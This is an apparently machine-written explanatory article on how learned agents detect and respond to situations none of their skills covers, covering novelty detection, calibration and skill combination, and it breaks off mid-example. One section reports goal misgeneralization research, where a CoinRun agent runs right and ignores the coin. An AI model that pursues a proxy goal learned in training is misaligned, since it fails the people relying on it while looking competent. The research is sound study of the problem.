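# What a learned agent does when none of its skills applies: exploring, combining skills, or turning to a more general learner

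## Skills, coverage and the kinds of novelty

An artificial agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, can learn its behaviour from experience instead of following rules that an engineer wrote. It often learns a set of skills, each of which serves one purpose and works when started in certain situations. Eventually the agent meets a situation that none of its skills covers. It can then explore, combine its existing skills, pass the problem to a slower, more general procedure, or back off and ask for help. Most research on these responses comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, with contributions from research on planning and language models.

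*Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates most of the problem with a small simulation. A robot is in a corridor, a row of grid cells with a light in the last one. It has skills for moving one cell left or right and for working the light switch when it is in the light's cell. It also has a planner, which strings skills together by predicting what each will do. To turn on the light, the robot plans to move to the last cell and press the switch. But a closed door stands between the second and third cells, and neither the skills nor the planner's model includes doors. The robot tries to move right, stays where it is, and raises a "stuck" flag because the predicted effect of the move did not occur. Its low-level motor commands could open the door, but it has no skill that combines them to do so.

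### States, actions and values

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. In the corridor, it consists of which cell the robot occupies and whether the light is on. An *action* is a choice the agent can make in that state, and a *reward* is a number the environment returns after the action (say 1 when the light goes on and 0 otherwise). A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *dynamics* are the rules by which actions lead from one state to the next. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, combines states, actions, rewards and dynamics, and requires that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

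The *action value* Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot is two cells short of the light. It needs two moves and a press, so the reward arrives on the third action and moving right is worth 0.9² = 0.81. If a closed door then blocks the way, a robot that keeps to its old policy pushes against the door forever and collects nothing. The true value of moving right is now 0, but the learned value is still 0.81. A table of action values doesn't show which entries are out of date.

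### Skills as options

Researchers commonly take their precise definition of a skill from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), who called it an *option* in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option has a starting set (the states in which the agent may begin it), a policy to follow while it runs, and a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. In their example of opening a door, the starting set contains states with a door present, the policy covers reaching, grasping and turning the knob, and the stopping rule ends the option once the door is open. Another example is a robot docking with its battery charger. The designer needs to write that policy only for states in which the charger is in sight, and the option stops when the robot docks or loses sight of the charger.

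Together, the starting sets give an estimate of the agent's *coverage*, meaning the situations in which at least one of its skills performs acceptably. This estimate can be wrong because each starting set is itself a designer's or learning algorithm's estimate of where a skill works under the conditions of training. In the corridor, for example, "move right" was available in the cell before the door but failed there. An agent can check whether it is outside every starting set, but if it is inside one that is no longer accurate, it may discover this only when the skill fails.

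The definition also implies that an agent never runs out of options, because Sutton and colleagues count every single action as an option that lasts one step. The robot at the door can always do something, but it has no option that works well enough, by a threshold that somebody has to set. Li and colleagues extend the idea of a starting set to a whole planner, whose set contains the states from which its next plan would bring the robot nearer the goal. The cell in front of a door belongs to that set when the door is open but not when it is shut.

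### Four kinds of novelty

A situation can fall outside coverage because any part of the decision process is new. The corridor gives an example of each.

| What is new | Example | What becomes of the old skills |
|---|---|---|
| States | The corridor has twenty cells; the robot trained in corridors of five | Usable, provided the policy gives sensible actions in cells it never visited |
| Goal | The robot must now turn the light off and return to the first cell | Usable as building blocks, but the learned action values add up the wrong reward |
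| Dynamics | Each "move right" now carries the robot two cells | They still run, but end somewhere else; some fail and others merely become inefficient |
| Objects or actions | A closed door, or a newly fitted gripper | Usable away from the door, useless at it; the gripper goes unused |

*NovPhy* (2023), a test environment for physical reasoning, divides novelty differently, into a hierarchy of eight levels from objects and agents up to goals and events. *RAPid-Learn* (2022) concentrates on the last row of the table. Its definition requires new entities, states and operators that do not overlap with the known ones, and an impasse in which the agent can still produce a plan but cannot carry it out. Some authors use the word novelty only for changes in the world. The dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) defines a novelty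 as a sudden change that nobody could anticipate. This definition excludes a robot that enters an unfamiliar building, even though the robot faces much the same decision.

The kind of novelty does not determine whether the old behaviour fails. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) sorts changes by how they affect the best solution, and a locked door can illustrate each case. If the door used to need one key and now needs two, the best solution gets longer and the old policy tends to fail. If it needs a different key, the best solution stays the same length, but the old policy may still fail until the agent learns to pick up the other key. If the door no longer needs a key, the old policy still works. The agent fetches a key it does not need, opens the door and collects its reward, and it may keep doing so indefinitely unless it explores.

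That last case is easy to overlook because it causes no failure. In one maze from the dissertation, lava that had been fatal became harmless, which opened a shorter route. Dreamer, a reinforcement learner that trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, never found the shortcut, though two other learners did adapt. An agent designed to respond only when something goes wrong would probably miss such changes too. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) accommodates them by classifying each novelty both by where it arises (in the world, in the observations or in the agent's internal state) and by whether it reduces performance.

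Researchers have studied some of the four kinds of novelty more than others. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists 55 environments for testing agents on situations absent from training. Of these, 42 vary the states, 29 the observations (such as colours or camera angles), 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. The survey assumes a fixed set of actions, so it does not count new actions. *NovGrid* also keeps the actions fixed, and it sets aside changes of reward. Published success rates on "unseen" tasks therefore tend to measure how agents handle new layouts and appearances, and should not be read as evidence about closed doors.

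### Interpolation and extrapolation

Researchers call it interpolation when an agent handles a new situation that lies between ones it trained on, and extrapolation when the situation lies beyond them. The simplest test, used in *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is whether each varying quantity stays within its training range. A situation can be within the range for one quantity and outside it for another.

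Training coverage is hard to judge even when only two quantities vary. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1, so the policy never has both below 1 at once. The survey calls a test with both at 0.5 combinatorial interpolation, because the policy has met each value separately but not together. A test with friction at 0.2, below the training range, is extrapolation.

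But the survey also gives a geometric definition, which limits combinatorial interpolation to the convex hull of the training cases (the smallest region that contains them and every straight line between any two of its points). Here the hull is a triangle with corners at (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0.5). The point (0.5, 0.5) lies outside it, so the example is extrapolation under this definition, although it is interpolation under the other.

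Whether a new situation lies between familiar ones also depends on how one describes them. Suppose a robot has practised while facing 10 degrees to either side of north, and a programmer records these headings as 10 and 350. The midpoint of the two numbers is 180, which is due south. If the programmer instead records each heading as a point on a circle, the midpoint is north. For some factors, no description helps. Colour schemes and game modes have no natural order, and the random seeds that generate game levels have no useful one. The level from seed 100 is not between the levels from seeds 99 and 101 in any sense that matters to a player.

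A good state description can also turn extrapolation into repetition. Li and colleagues train their robot to open a door using a state that contains only the nearest object the robot can interact with, here the door. A corridor with five doors is then the same situation repeated five times. If the state described the whole corridor, five doors would be a new state far from anything in training. However, somebody must choose what to leave out, and a detail that did not matter in training may matter later.

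When the varying factor is a number, an agent may be able to generalise to values near those it trained on, even if they don't lie between them. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) uses linear approximations of the dynamics and reward around a single training case to generate practice data for neighbouring cases. This suits a slightly different friction but not a new door, because no small change in a corridor's parameters produces a door. Consistent with this, the 2021 survey ranks interpolation along an ordered factor as probably the easiest kind of generalisation, and extrapolation to unseen values of an unordered factor as the hardest. According to the survey, there is no reason to expect an ordinary learned policy to get entirely unseen values right.

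### The hidden-task view

Describing tasks so that they all look alike does not guarantee that an agent can handle new ones. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) hid the walls and the goal of a maze from the agent, so that all mazes looked identical, and trained a policy with memory on 128 of them. The policy succeeded 85% of the time on the training mazes but only about as often as a random policy on new ones. According to the paper, such an agent feels out the walls by moving, works out which training maze it is in, and follows the solution it remembers for that maze, so it has no solution to follow in a new one.

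Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training leaves many possible environments consistent with the agent's experience. When the agent enters a new environment, it does not know which of these it is in, so the task's identity acts as a hidden part of the state. Gathering information can therefore be the best action even when the agent can observe everything in its environment.

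Suppose a robot stands before two doors. One leads to its goal, worth 1, and the other to a staircase down which it will fall, worth −2. A sign shows which door is safe, and the robot's camera sees the sign perfectly. But the robot learned to read signs in a handful of buildings, and on the strength of that training this one could equally well mean left or right. The robot may also look through a window first, which settles the question and costs 0.1. Ignoring discounting, the pay-offs are:

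| Behaviour | If left is safe | If right is safe | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Open the right door | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Look, then open the safe door | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Looking is best only because the robot cannot tell which building it is in. A robot that could read the sign would open the correct door at once and collect a reward of 1. If the left door is safe with probability p, opening it at once is worth 3p − 2 on average, which exceeds 0.9 only when p is above about 0.97. In general, if looking reduces the reward by c and the wrong door carries a penalty of L, the robot should skip the look only when its confidence exceeds 1 − c/(1 + L). If the penalty for a fall rises from 2 to 20, the required confidence rises to about 99.5%.

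This example takes its rewards of 1, −2 and 0 from a proof by Ghosh and colleagues and adds the window. Without the window or memory, the best policy is to stay put, even though that is the wrong action in both possible tasks. No mixture of the two expert policies would produce that action, so an agent that only combines its skills would miss the best policy here.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this by giving each possible MDP a prior probability and updating these probabilities on the training data. Each episode then draws one MDP at random from the updated distribution, and the agent must act without seeing which one it got. They call this an *epistemic POMDP* (a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, is one in which the agent sees only part of the state). If the real environment comes from the prior, a policy's expected reward in a new environment equals its expected reward in the epistemic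 POMDP. Work on Bayesian reinforcement learning reaches an equivalent problem by adding the agent's current beliefs to the state, which gives a belief-state or *Bayes-adaptive* MDP. An optimal policy there looks through the window exactly when the information is expected to gain more reward than looking gives up.

A simple experiment by the same group shows that standard training does not produce such behaviour. An agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture, losing one point for each wrong guess and trying again until it was right or had used up 20 steps. It could learn every label for the 10,000 training pictures, so it never needed a second guess. When its first guess on a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until the episode ended. A variant that tried labels from most to least probable did equally well in training and clearly better on new pictures.

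The hidden-task view's guarantee depends on the prior. If the prior contains no doors, the closed door in the corridor has probability zero, and no observation can raise it. The view seems most useful when a designer can list what might vary, such as layouts, goals or friction, and less useful for objects that nobody thought of. Even with such a list, computing the optimal policy exactly is infeasible in all but the simplest problems, so practical methods approximate it.

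### The responses

An agent must detect that none of its skills applies before it can respond. One common sign is disagreement within an ensemble, a group of models trained separately for the same task. Once the robot at the door has detected this, it can respond in several ways.

- It can combine or switch between the skills it has, for instance by trying on the door handle the arm movement that works the light switch.
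- It can explore, following what Lopes and Montesano (2014), in *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, call an exploration policy, which selects actions for what they teach and generally differs from the best policy for the task.
- If its designers trained it on many different tasks so that it learned how to adapt (meta-reinforcement learning), it can use its first attempts at the door to adjust its behaviour.
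- It can hand the problem to a planner or to a new reinforcement learner, as Li and colleagues do when they train a short policy that opens the door and then returns control to the planner.
- It can hand the problem to a large pretrained model, which may have picked up from text and images what people do with door handles.
- It can retreat to a part of the corridor that its skills do cover, or ask a person to open the door.

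## Detecting that no skill applies

A detector for unfamiliar situations usually computes a score that should rise as the situation becomes less like training, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Detectors differ mainly in what they score (states, actions, outcomes or expected reward), which determines the kinds of novelty they can detect. A planning agent can do without a score and instead check whether its planner finds a plan.

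### Failed plans and starting sets

The most direct signal comes when a planner cannot find a sequence of skills that reaches the goal. This happens before the agent acts, so the agent wastes little effort. But it happens only if the planner's model includes the obstacle. The corridor robot's model had no doors, so its planner kept finding plans that ignored them.

An agent can catch such cases by checking the result of each step. In *RAPid-Learn*, every operator (a symbolic description of a skill) lists the conditions that must hold before it runs and the effects that should hold afterwards. In one example, an agent in a Minecraft-like world needs rubber to make a pogo stick, but a new kind of rubber tree appears that yields rubber only after the agent places a tap in front of it. The agent runs "extract rubber", ends up with no rubber, and treats the mismatch as an impasse. The check also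 identifies which skill failed, so the agent knows where to begin repairs. However, it covers only the listed effects, so a skill that fetched the rubber but broke something else would pass. It also comes after the action, which is too late if the agent cannot undo what it did.

The agent can check before acting whether its state lies outside every starting set, but a starting set can be out of date, as in the corridor example. Nobody can list every camera image from which a robot's skill works, so a learned model has to judge whether an image belongs in the starting set. That model also needs to score how unfamiliar the image is.

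### Scores for unfamiliarity

One such score is disagreement within an ensemble. The designer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where the data determined the answer and disagree elsewhere. If the networks choose actions, the detector can count votes. With five networks and a threshold of four, it raises an alarm when no action gets at least four votes. Zisselman and colleagues use this kind of vote to switch their agent from acting to exploring. If the networks predict numbers, the score is the variance of their predictions.

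Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, used an ensemble of reward predictors to make an agent ask for help. For each image, the agent could name one of ten digits, which gave a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise, or ask for help, which always gave 0.25. The agent trained on handwritten digits and then saw pictures of clothing. Suppose five networks estimate the reward for calling a boot a "7" at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0. An agent that goes by the average estimate, 0.5, guesses "7", while one that goes by the lowest, 0, asks for help and receives the certain 0.25.

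The method, called k-of-N, draws N reward networks and improves the policy under the k that give it the lowest reward. With k = 1 and N = 20, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only 2% of new digits. The letters it failed to flag, such as o, s and z, resemble digits. These figures come from optimising the policy separately for each image. When one policy had to serve all the clothing images, the agent asked for help on only 29% of them.

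Networks trained in similar ways can also make the same mistakes. An ensemble that predicts the next state measures only how much its predictions differ from one another, not how much they differ from what happened. If a closed door appears next to a cell the robot has visited a thousand times, every network still predicts that the robot will move through, so their disagreement stays low even though they are wrong.

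A detector based on a dynamics model does make that comparison. It predicts the next state from the current state and action, waits for the outcome and scores the error. A common version is the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, include among eight detectors they compare. Each network in the ensemble draws several possible next states, ŝ′, and the score is the squared distance from the actual next state s′ to the nearest of them:

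score = minimum over all samples of ‖s′ − ŝ′‖²

The score should jump when the robot pushes against the door and does not move. It can also be high when nothing is wrong, because some ordinary transitions, such as a foot striking uneven ground, are hard to predict.

A random target network lets an agent compute a prediction error without waiting for an outcome. The designer fixes one network at random weights and trains a second to reproduce its outputs on the training data. The second network should match the first on familiar inputs, but it isn't trained to match it elsewhere. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, applied this method to robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations, using both the robot's observations and its planned actions as inputs. The resulting score was one of their two most accurate in simulation. But they noticed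 that learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the camera images.

The same group tested a method based on distance to the training data. It compresses the training observations, sorts them into 64 clusters and measures how far a new observation lies from the nearest cluster's centre. It tended to raise alarms quickly on the real robots, but it was never the most accurate method in simulation. It also misses any fault that leaves each observation looking normal. For example, one fault in *OOD-RL-Bench* replaces each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier, so each observation is familiar and its distance from the training data is normal.

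Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that uncertainty and distance scores do not measure whether an input is out-of-distribution. A smudged 4 that might be a 9 makes a classifier uncertain although such digits are common in training, and an input can be far from the training data in a network's internal features without being out-of-distribution. They argue that larger models, more data and better estimates of epistemic uncertainty do not fix this. Their argument concerns detectors built on supervised models. An agent also needs to predict whether its skill will work, which a new object in the background may not affect. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a second stage, in which a model that handles both images and text discards anomalies that do not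 threaten the task.

The agent can also estimate how much its return might vary. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to predict two quantities for each state and action: the action value Q (the average return) and the average squared return M. The variance of the return is then M − Q². If a robot beside a trap is equally likely to get a return of 1 or 0, Q and M are both 0.5, so the variance is 0.25. If the robot is certain to get a return of 0.5, Q is still 0.5 but M is 0.25, so the variance is 0. When the variance exceeds a threshold, the agent asks an expert what to do.

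Of the five states the agent rated most variable, 80% were truly among the top five on a map with traps, but only 20% were on a map with a risky shortcut. In both cases the variance came from a slippery floor, where the agent's chosen move worked less than half the time, not from novelty. The score therefore identifies risky states, including ones the agent has often encountered. In a state unlike any in training, Q and M are both extrapolations, and their difference may mean little. A threshold on low predicted return has the same weakness. At the closed door, the corridor robot's learned value for moving right was still 0.81.

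### Setting the threshold

A designer usually sets the threshold using familiar data held back from training. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, fitted each detector to 30 ordinary episodes and scored 20 others. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores, so that about 5% of ordinary steps would raise an alarm. All fifteen detectors had false-alarm rates close to 5% on new episodes.

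The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of score. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, which used a lunar-landing game, PEDM was best at ranking faulty steps above normal ones. But with its threshold set to the highest score seen on held-out normal data, it raised alarms on average 272 steps after the fault began, in episodes with only 334 steps left. In the later comparison, which used a 95th-percentile threshold, the delay was 12.5 steps. The games and faults differed too, so the threshold may not account for the whole improvement.

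Conformal calibration gives a percentile threshold a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Suppose a robot completes 19 successful runs, and the designer records the highest score in each. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the other 19. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores therefore limits false alarms to 5% of successful runs, whatever the shape of the distribution of scores. Xu and colleagues vary the threshold during a run, because a score that is normal while the robot reaches for a towel may be abnormal while it folds the towel.

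The guarantee holds only if new runs come from the same conditions as the runs used to set the threshold. When Xu and colleagues started a towel-folding robot with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar blue spatula nearby, thresholds set under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs with the crumpled towel helped, but a designer can do that only after encountering the new situation and seeing the robot succeed in it.

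Calibrating on familiar data also doesn't show how much novelty the detector will miss. A detector that raises alarms at random on 5% of steps satisfies the same false-alarm limit as a good one. The designer needs examples of novelty to measure the detection rate or to choose a threshold that balances missed novelty against false alarms. Faults invented for testing can serve as these examples, but a threshold tuned to noisy sensors may be wrong for a closed door. Xu and colleagues and *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) both calibrate on successful runs alone, which avoids tuning to the wrong failures but doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

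### Comparisons of detectors

The two 2026 comparisons by Mittag and colleagues report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A detector that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC is easy to inflate because many scores drift upwards during an episode even when nothing goes wrong. If an evaluator compares the steps after a fault with earlier steps in the same run, any score that rises with time looks like a good detector. Mittag and colleagues instead compare each step with the same moment in a twin run that has no fault. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, this lowered the AUROC of a detector based on diverging trajectories from 0.901 to 0.539.

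No detector in that benchmark was best for every fault. The best detector for each fault scored at least 0.997 on noisy, missing or scrambled sensor readings and on a sudden shift in the observations. The best scores were 0.927 for movements scaled up after every action and 0.919 for a stuck engine control. They were much lower for delayed observations (0.697) and for a change in the dynamics of just one of the four actions (0.636).

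The later comparison covered fifteen detectors in six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Selected results are:

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average steps to first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI (forward and reverse dynamics models) | 0.958 | 12.8% | 11.1 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 22.0% | 12.5 |
| Error of a single dynamics model | 0.911 | 24.0% | 11.8 |
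| Ensemble disagreement | 0.864 | 34.5% | 27.1 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.827 | 38.5% | 53.1 |
| Density of the training states | 0.715 | 60.8% | 47.2 |

ACTI, the new method, compares a forward model, which predicts the next state, with a backward model, which infers the previous one. A version with only the forward model had a statistically indistinguishable AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, and Mittag and colleagues recommend using it instead. Much of ACTI's advantage seems to come from simpler design choices. Averaging the score over 20 steps, rather than scoring each step alone, added 0.040 to the AUROC for faults of medium severity. Comparing the score with what is normal at that point in an episode added 0.009. Including the action in the models added 0.010 across all severities.

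These results favour detectors that check predictions against outcomes, but only for certain kinds of novelty. The table averages over the four faults that met the study's conditions in all six environments. Three corrupt the recorded observations, and the fourth jams the agent's controls. The two hardest faults from the lunar-landing benchmark met those conditions in only two environments each, so the averages exclude them. None of the nine faults in the two studies adds an object or changes the goal.

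The robot-arm experiments by Xu and colleagues test novelty closer to what an agent would meet in a home, and their results are weaker. They report an average of about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots, giving equal weight to the share of failures caught and the share of successes correctly passed. Random guessing would give 50%. Even these figures use the best-performing detection score for each task, which a designer would not know in advance.

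### How many alarms are real

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's steps are novel, and a detector catches 95% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Over 10,000 steps:

| | Steps | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 590 |

Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real. If each alarm calls a person, that person makes about five wasted trips for every useful one. The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common novel steps are. It rises to 68% if 10% of steps are novel and falls to 2% if only 0.1% are.

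The example is also more favorable than the evidence supports. ACTI had a false-alarm rate of 12.8% at 95% detection, the lowest of the fifteen detectors. If 1% of cases were novel, about 7% of its alarms would be real. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common novelty is.

An agent can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. If errors at successive steps were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 0.25% and the detection rate from 95% to 90%, and about 78% of the double alarms would be real. In practice the gain will be smaller because errors tend to cluster. A shadow that confuses a camera at one step, for example, is usually still there at the next. Waiting also delays the alarm. When Mittag and colleagues averaged ACTI's score over 20 steps, the first alarm came 6.2 steps after the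 fault instead of 2.2, and those four extra steps could matter if the agent is near a staircase. Such an average resembles the running estimates of reliability in some models of human decision-making.

### Confident errors far from the data

The score can also stay low in a situation the agent has never met. This error is more dangerous than a false alarm, which is at least noticeable, and standard neural networks are prone to it. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a common type of classifier almost always gives high-confidence predictions far from its training data.

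These networks consist of linear pieces. If an input moves far enough in one direction, it eventually stays on a single piece, where each class's score changes in proportion to distance. The gap between the leading class and the others therefore usually keeps growing. For example, if a network classifies a door as open or shut and the score for "open" leads by 2, the usual conversion to probabilities gives a confidence of 88%. Five times further out on the same line through the origin, the lead is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, even though there is less evidence for the answer. Pixel values have a maximum, so confidence on images cannot grow without limit, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out, but it can still be high.

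Hein and colleagues reduced this overconfidence by also training the network to be unsure on inputs away from the training data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class whose score overtakes the others far from that data. Neither method helps much when a new situation looks similar to an old one but differs in a detail that matters.

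Action values have a related problem, because an agent picks the action with the highest estimate. In the clothing experiment, calling a boot a digit has no sensible reward, so the ten estimates are arbitrary. If each had an independent 20% chance of exceeding the 0.25 reward for asking for help, at least one would exceed it 89% of the time, and the agent would choose a digit instead of asking. Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that an agent with a single reward network asked for help on fewer than 2% of the clothing images, which this effect helps to explain. An alarm for low predicted reward would not have gone off, because the agent had selected the highest of ten arbitrary estimates.

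### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A skill can also run exactly as it did in training and still fail, because the agent learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their formal definition requires that the agent get low reward in the new environment and that its behaviour be more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for an arbitrary policy. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. Their slides give the example of an agent whose picture of the game has the wrong contrast.

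Their main experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues then placed it at random. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the agent could not learn from the rewards which of the two was the goal.

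The success rate alone can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running right often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the designer has to realise that the coin's position might change, and choosing a detection threshold requires the same foresight.

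Most of the signals above would miss the misplaced coin. The character's jumps have their predicted effects, it stands in the kind of place where its skill normally starts, and networks trained on the same levels would probably agree on moving right. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several detectors on this case over 1,000 levels. Whenever a detector raised an alarm, a second agent, trained with randomly placed coins, chose the action.

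Five detectors measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. With the threshold at the 20th percentile of training scores, the agent asked for help on about 20% of steps in the changed levels, which is roughly the rate expected if nothing had changed. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. All five did worse than asking at random moments, which got the agent some help early in the level. A detector that looked for anomalies in the agent's internal features did about as well as random asking, and its alarms did not coincide with the coin.

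To see whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained two controllers directly on the changed levels to decide when to call the second agent. One used the game's image and called the second agent on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and on none when it was not. The other used the original agent's internal features and called the second agent less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). It had learned to make the call near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the original agent's features probably do not represent the coin. In training, the agent could earn every reward by running right, without telling a coin from the background.

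## Combining and switching between existing skills

An agent in a situation that none of its skills covers may still be able to solve the problem by adjusting one skill, blending several or switching between them, often with little or no new learning. How well this works depends on whether the agent combines the skills' parameters, actions or goals.

### Interpolating a skill's parameters

The simplest case is a single skill with adjustable settings. In *Learning Parameterized Skills*, Castro da Silva (2015) used a simulated arm that throws darts at targets anywhere on the walls and ceiling of a room. The arm has three links but a motor at only one joint, so it has to build up momentum before releasing the dart. Thirty-seven numbers control each throw. Of these, 35 shape the motor's torque, one sets the end point of the torque pattern, and one sets the moment of release.

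When the arm learned each new target from scratch, it needed an average of 22.6 policy updates, with 20 throws per update, to land the dart within 5 centimetres. Castro da Silva instead had the arm learn good throws for a sample of targets, then fitted functions that predict the 37 numbers defining a throw from the target's position. With 24 sample targets, the first throw at a new target missed by about 30 centimetres on average. With 20 sample targets, the arm needed two more updates to get within 5 centimetres, or about 40 throws instead of 450. Learning the sample throws also takes practice, so the method saves practice overall only if the arm will face many targets.

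The fitted functions are discontinuous at targets almost directly above the arm, because throws to the left mirror throws to the right and the two groups have quite different parameters. A single function fitted across the discontinuity would blend the two movements, so Castro da Silva fitted each group separately and trained a classifier to choose between them.

Such a mixture can fail even when both movements reach the same goal. Suppose an arm has two links, each 1 metre long, and must reach an object 1 metre across and 1 metre up. It can lay the first link flat and bend the elbow up by 90 degrees, or point the first link straight up and bend the elbow down by 90 degrees. The average of these poses has the first link at 45 degrees and a straight elbow, which puts the hand about 59 centimetres beyond the object.

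### Averaging actions

The same problem arises when an agent averages the actions of two separate skills. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a pillar. One skill would steer 30 degrees left to avoid it, and another would steer 30 degrees right. Averaging the two actions keeps the robot heading straight into the pillar.

Averaging two skills' actions works when every action between them would also work. Skills that steer 20 and 30 degrees left average to 25 degrees, which also clears the pillar. If one skill steers left and the other right, the robot could instead pick one at random and keep to it. But if it picked again at every step, the left and right turns could cancel out, and it might still hit the pillar.

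Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Option Keyboard: Combining Skills in Reinforcement Learning* for combining the goals of skills instead of their actions. They point out that two ways of grasping an object share a goal, but a blend of the two movements may not grasp anything. If the robot at the pillar scores each action by how well it serves the shared goal of getting past, driving straight ahead scores badly. To compute these scores without learning a new skill, the robot needs to know what each existing skill would lead to.

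### Successor features

*Successor features* are one way to store that knowledge. The designer first chooses some features, written φ, which are numbers that describe what happens at each step. For a robot that collects blocks, φ could be the number of red blocks and the number of blue blocks it has just picked up. A task is then a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum:

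r = φ · w

With w = (1, 0) only red blocks count, and with w = (0.5, 0.5) each block of either colour is worth 0.5. The successor features of a policy π, written ψ, are the discounted sum of features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …

ψ has the same form as the action value Q, with features in place of rewards, so an agent can learn it with the same algorithms. Since the weights stay the same at every step, they factor out of the sum, and the action value for any task is Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w. An agent that has learned ψ for a skill can therefore evaluate that skill on a new task with one multiplication per feature. If it isn't given the new weights, it can estimate them by fitting the rewards it receives to the features it observes.

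The reward has to be linear in the features. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each pair of one red and one blue block, and nothing for unpaired blocks. No choice of w can express this reward with the two features above, although the designer could add a third that records a completed pair. Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, note that any reward becomes linear if there is one feature for every combination of state, action and next state. But a world with 100 states and four actions would then need 40,000 features.

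### Generalized policy improvement

An agent with several policies can evaluate all of them on the new task and act on the best result. *Generalized policy improvement*, or GPI, does this separately in every state:

π(s) = the action a that maximises [ the largest ψᵢ(s, a) · w over all base policies i ]

Suppose the block-collecting robot stands at a junction with three passages. It has learned one policy for red blocks and one for blue blocks. Each pair in the table gives the discounted amounts of red and blue the robot can expect to collect if it makes that first move and then follows that policy.

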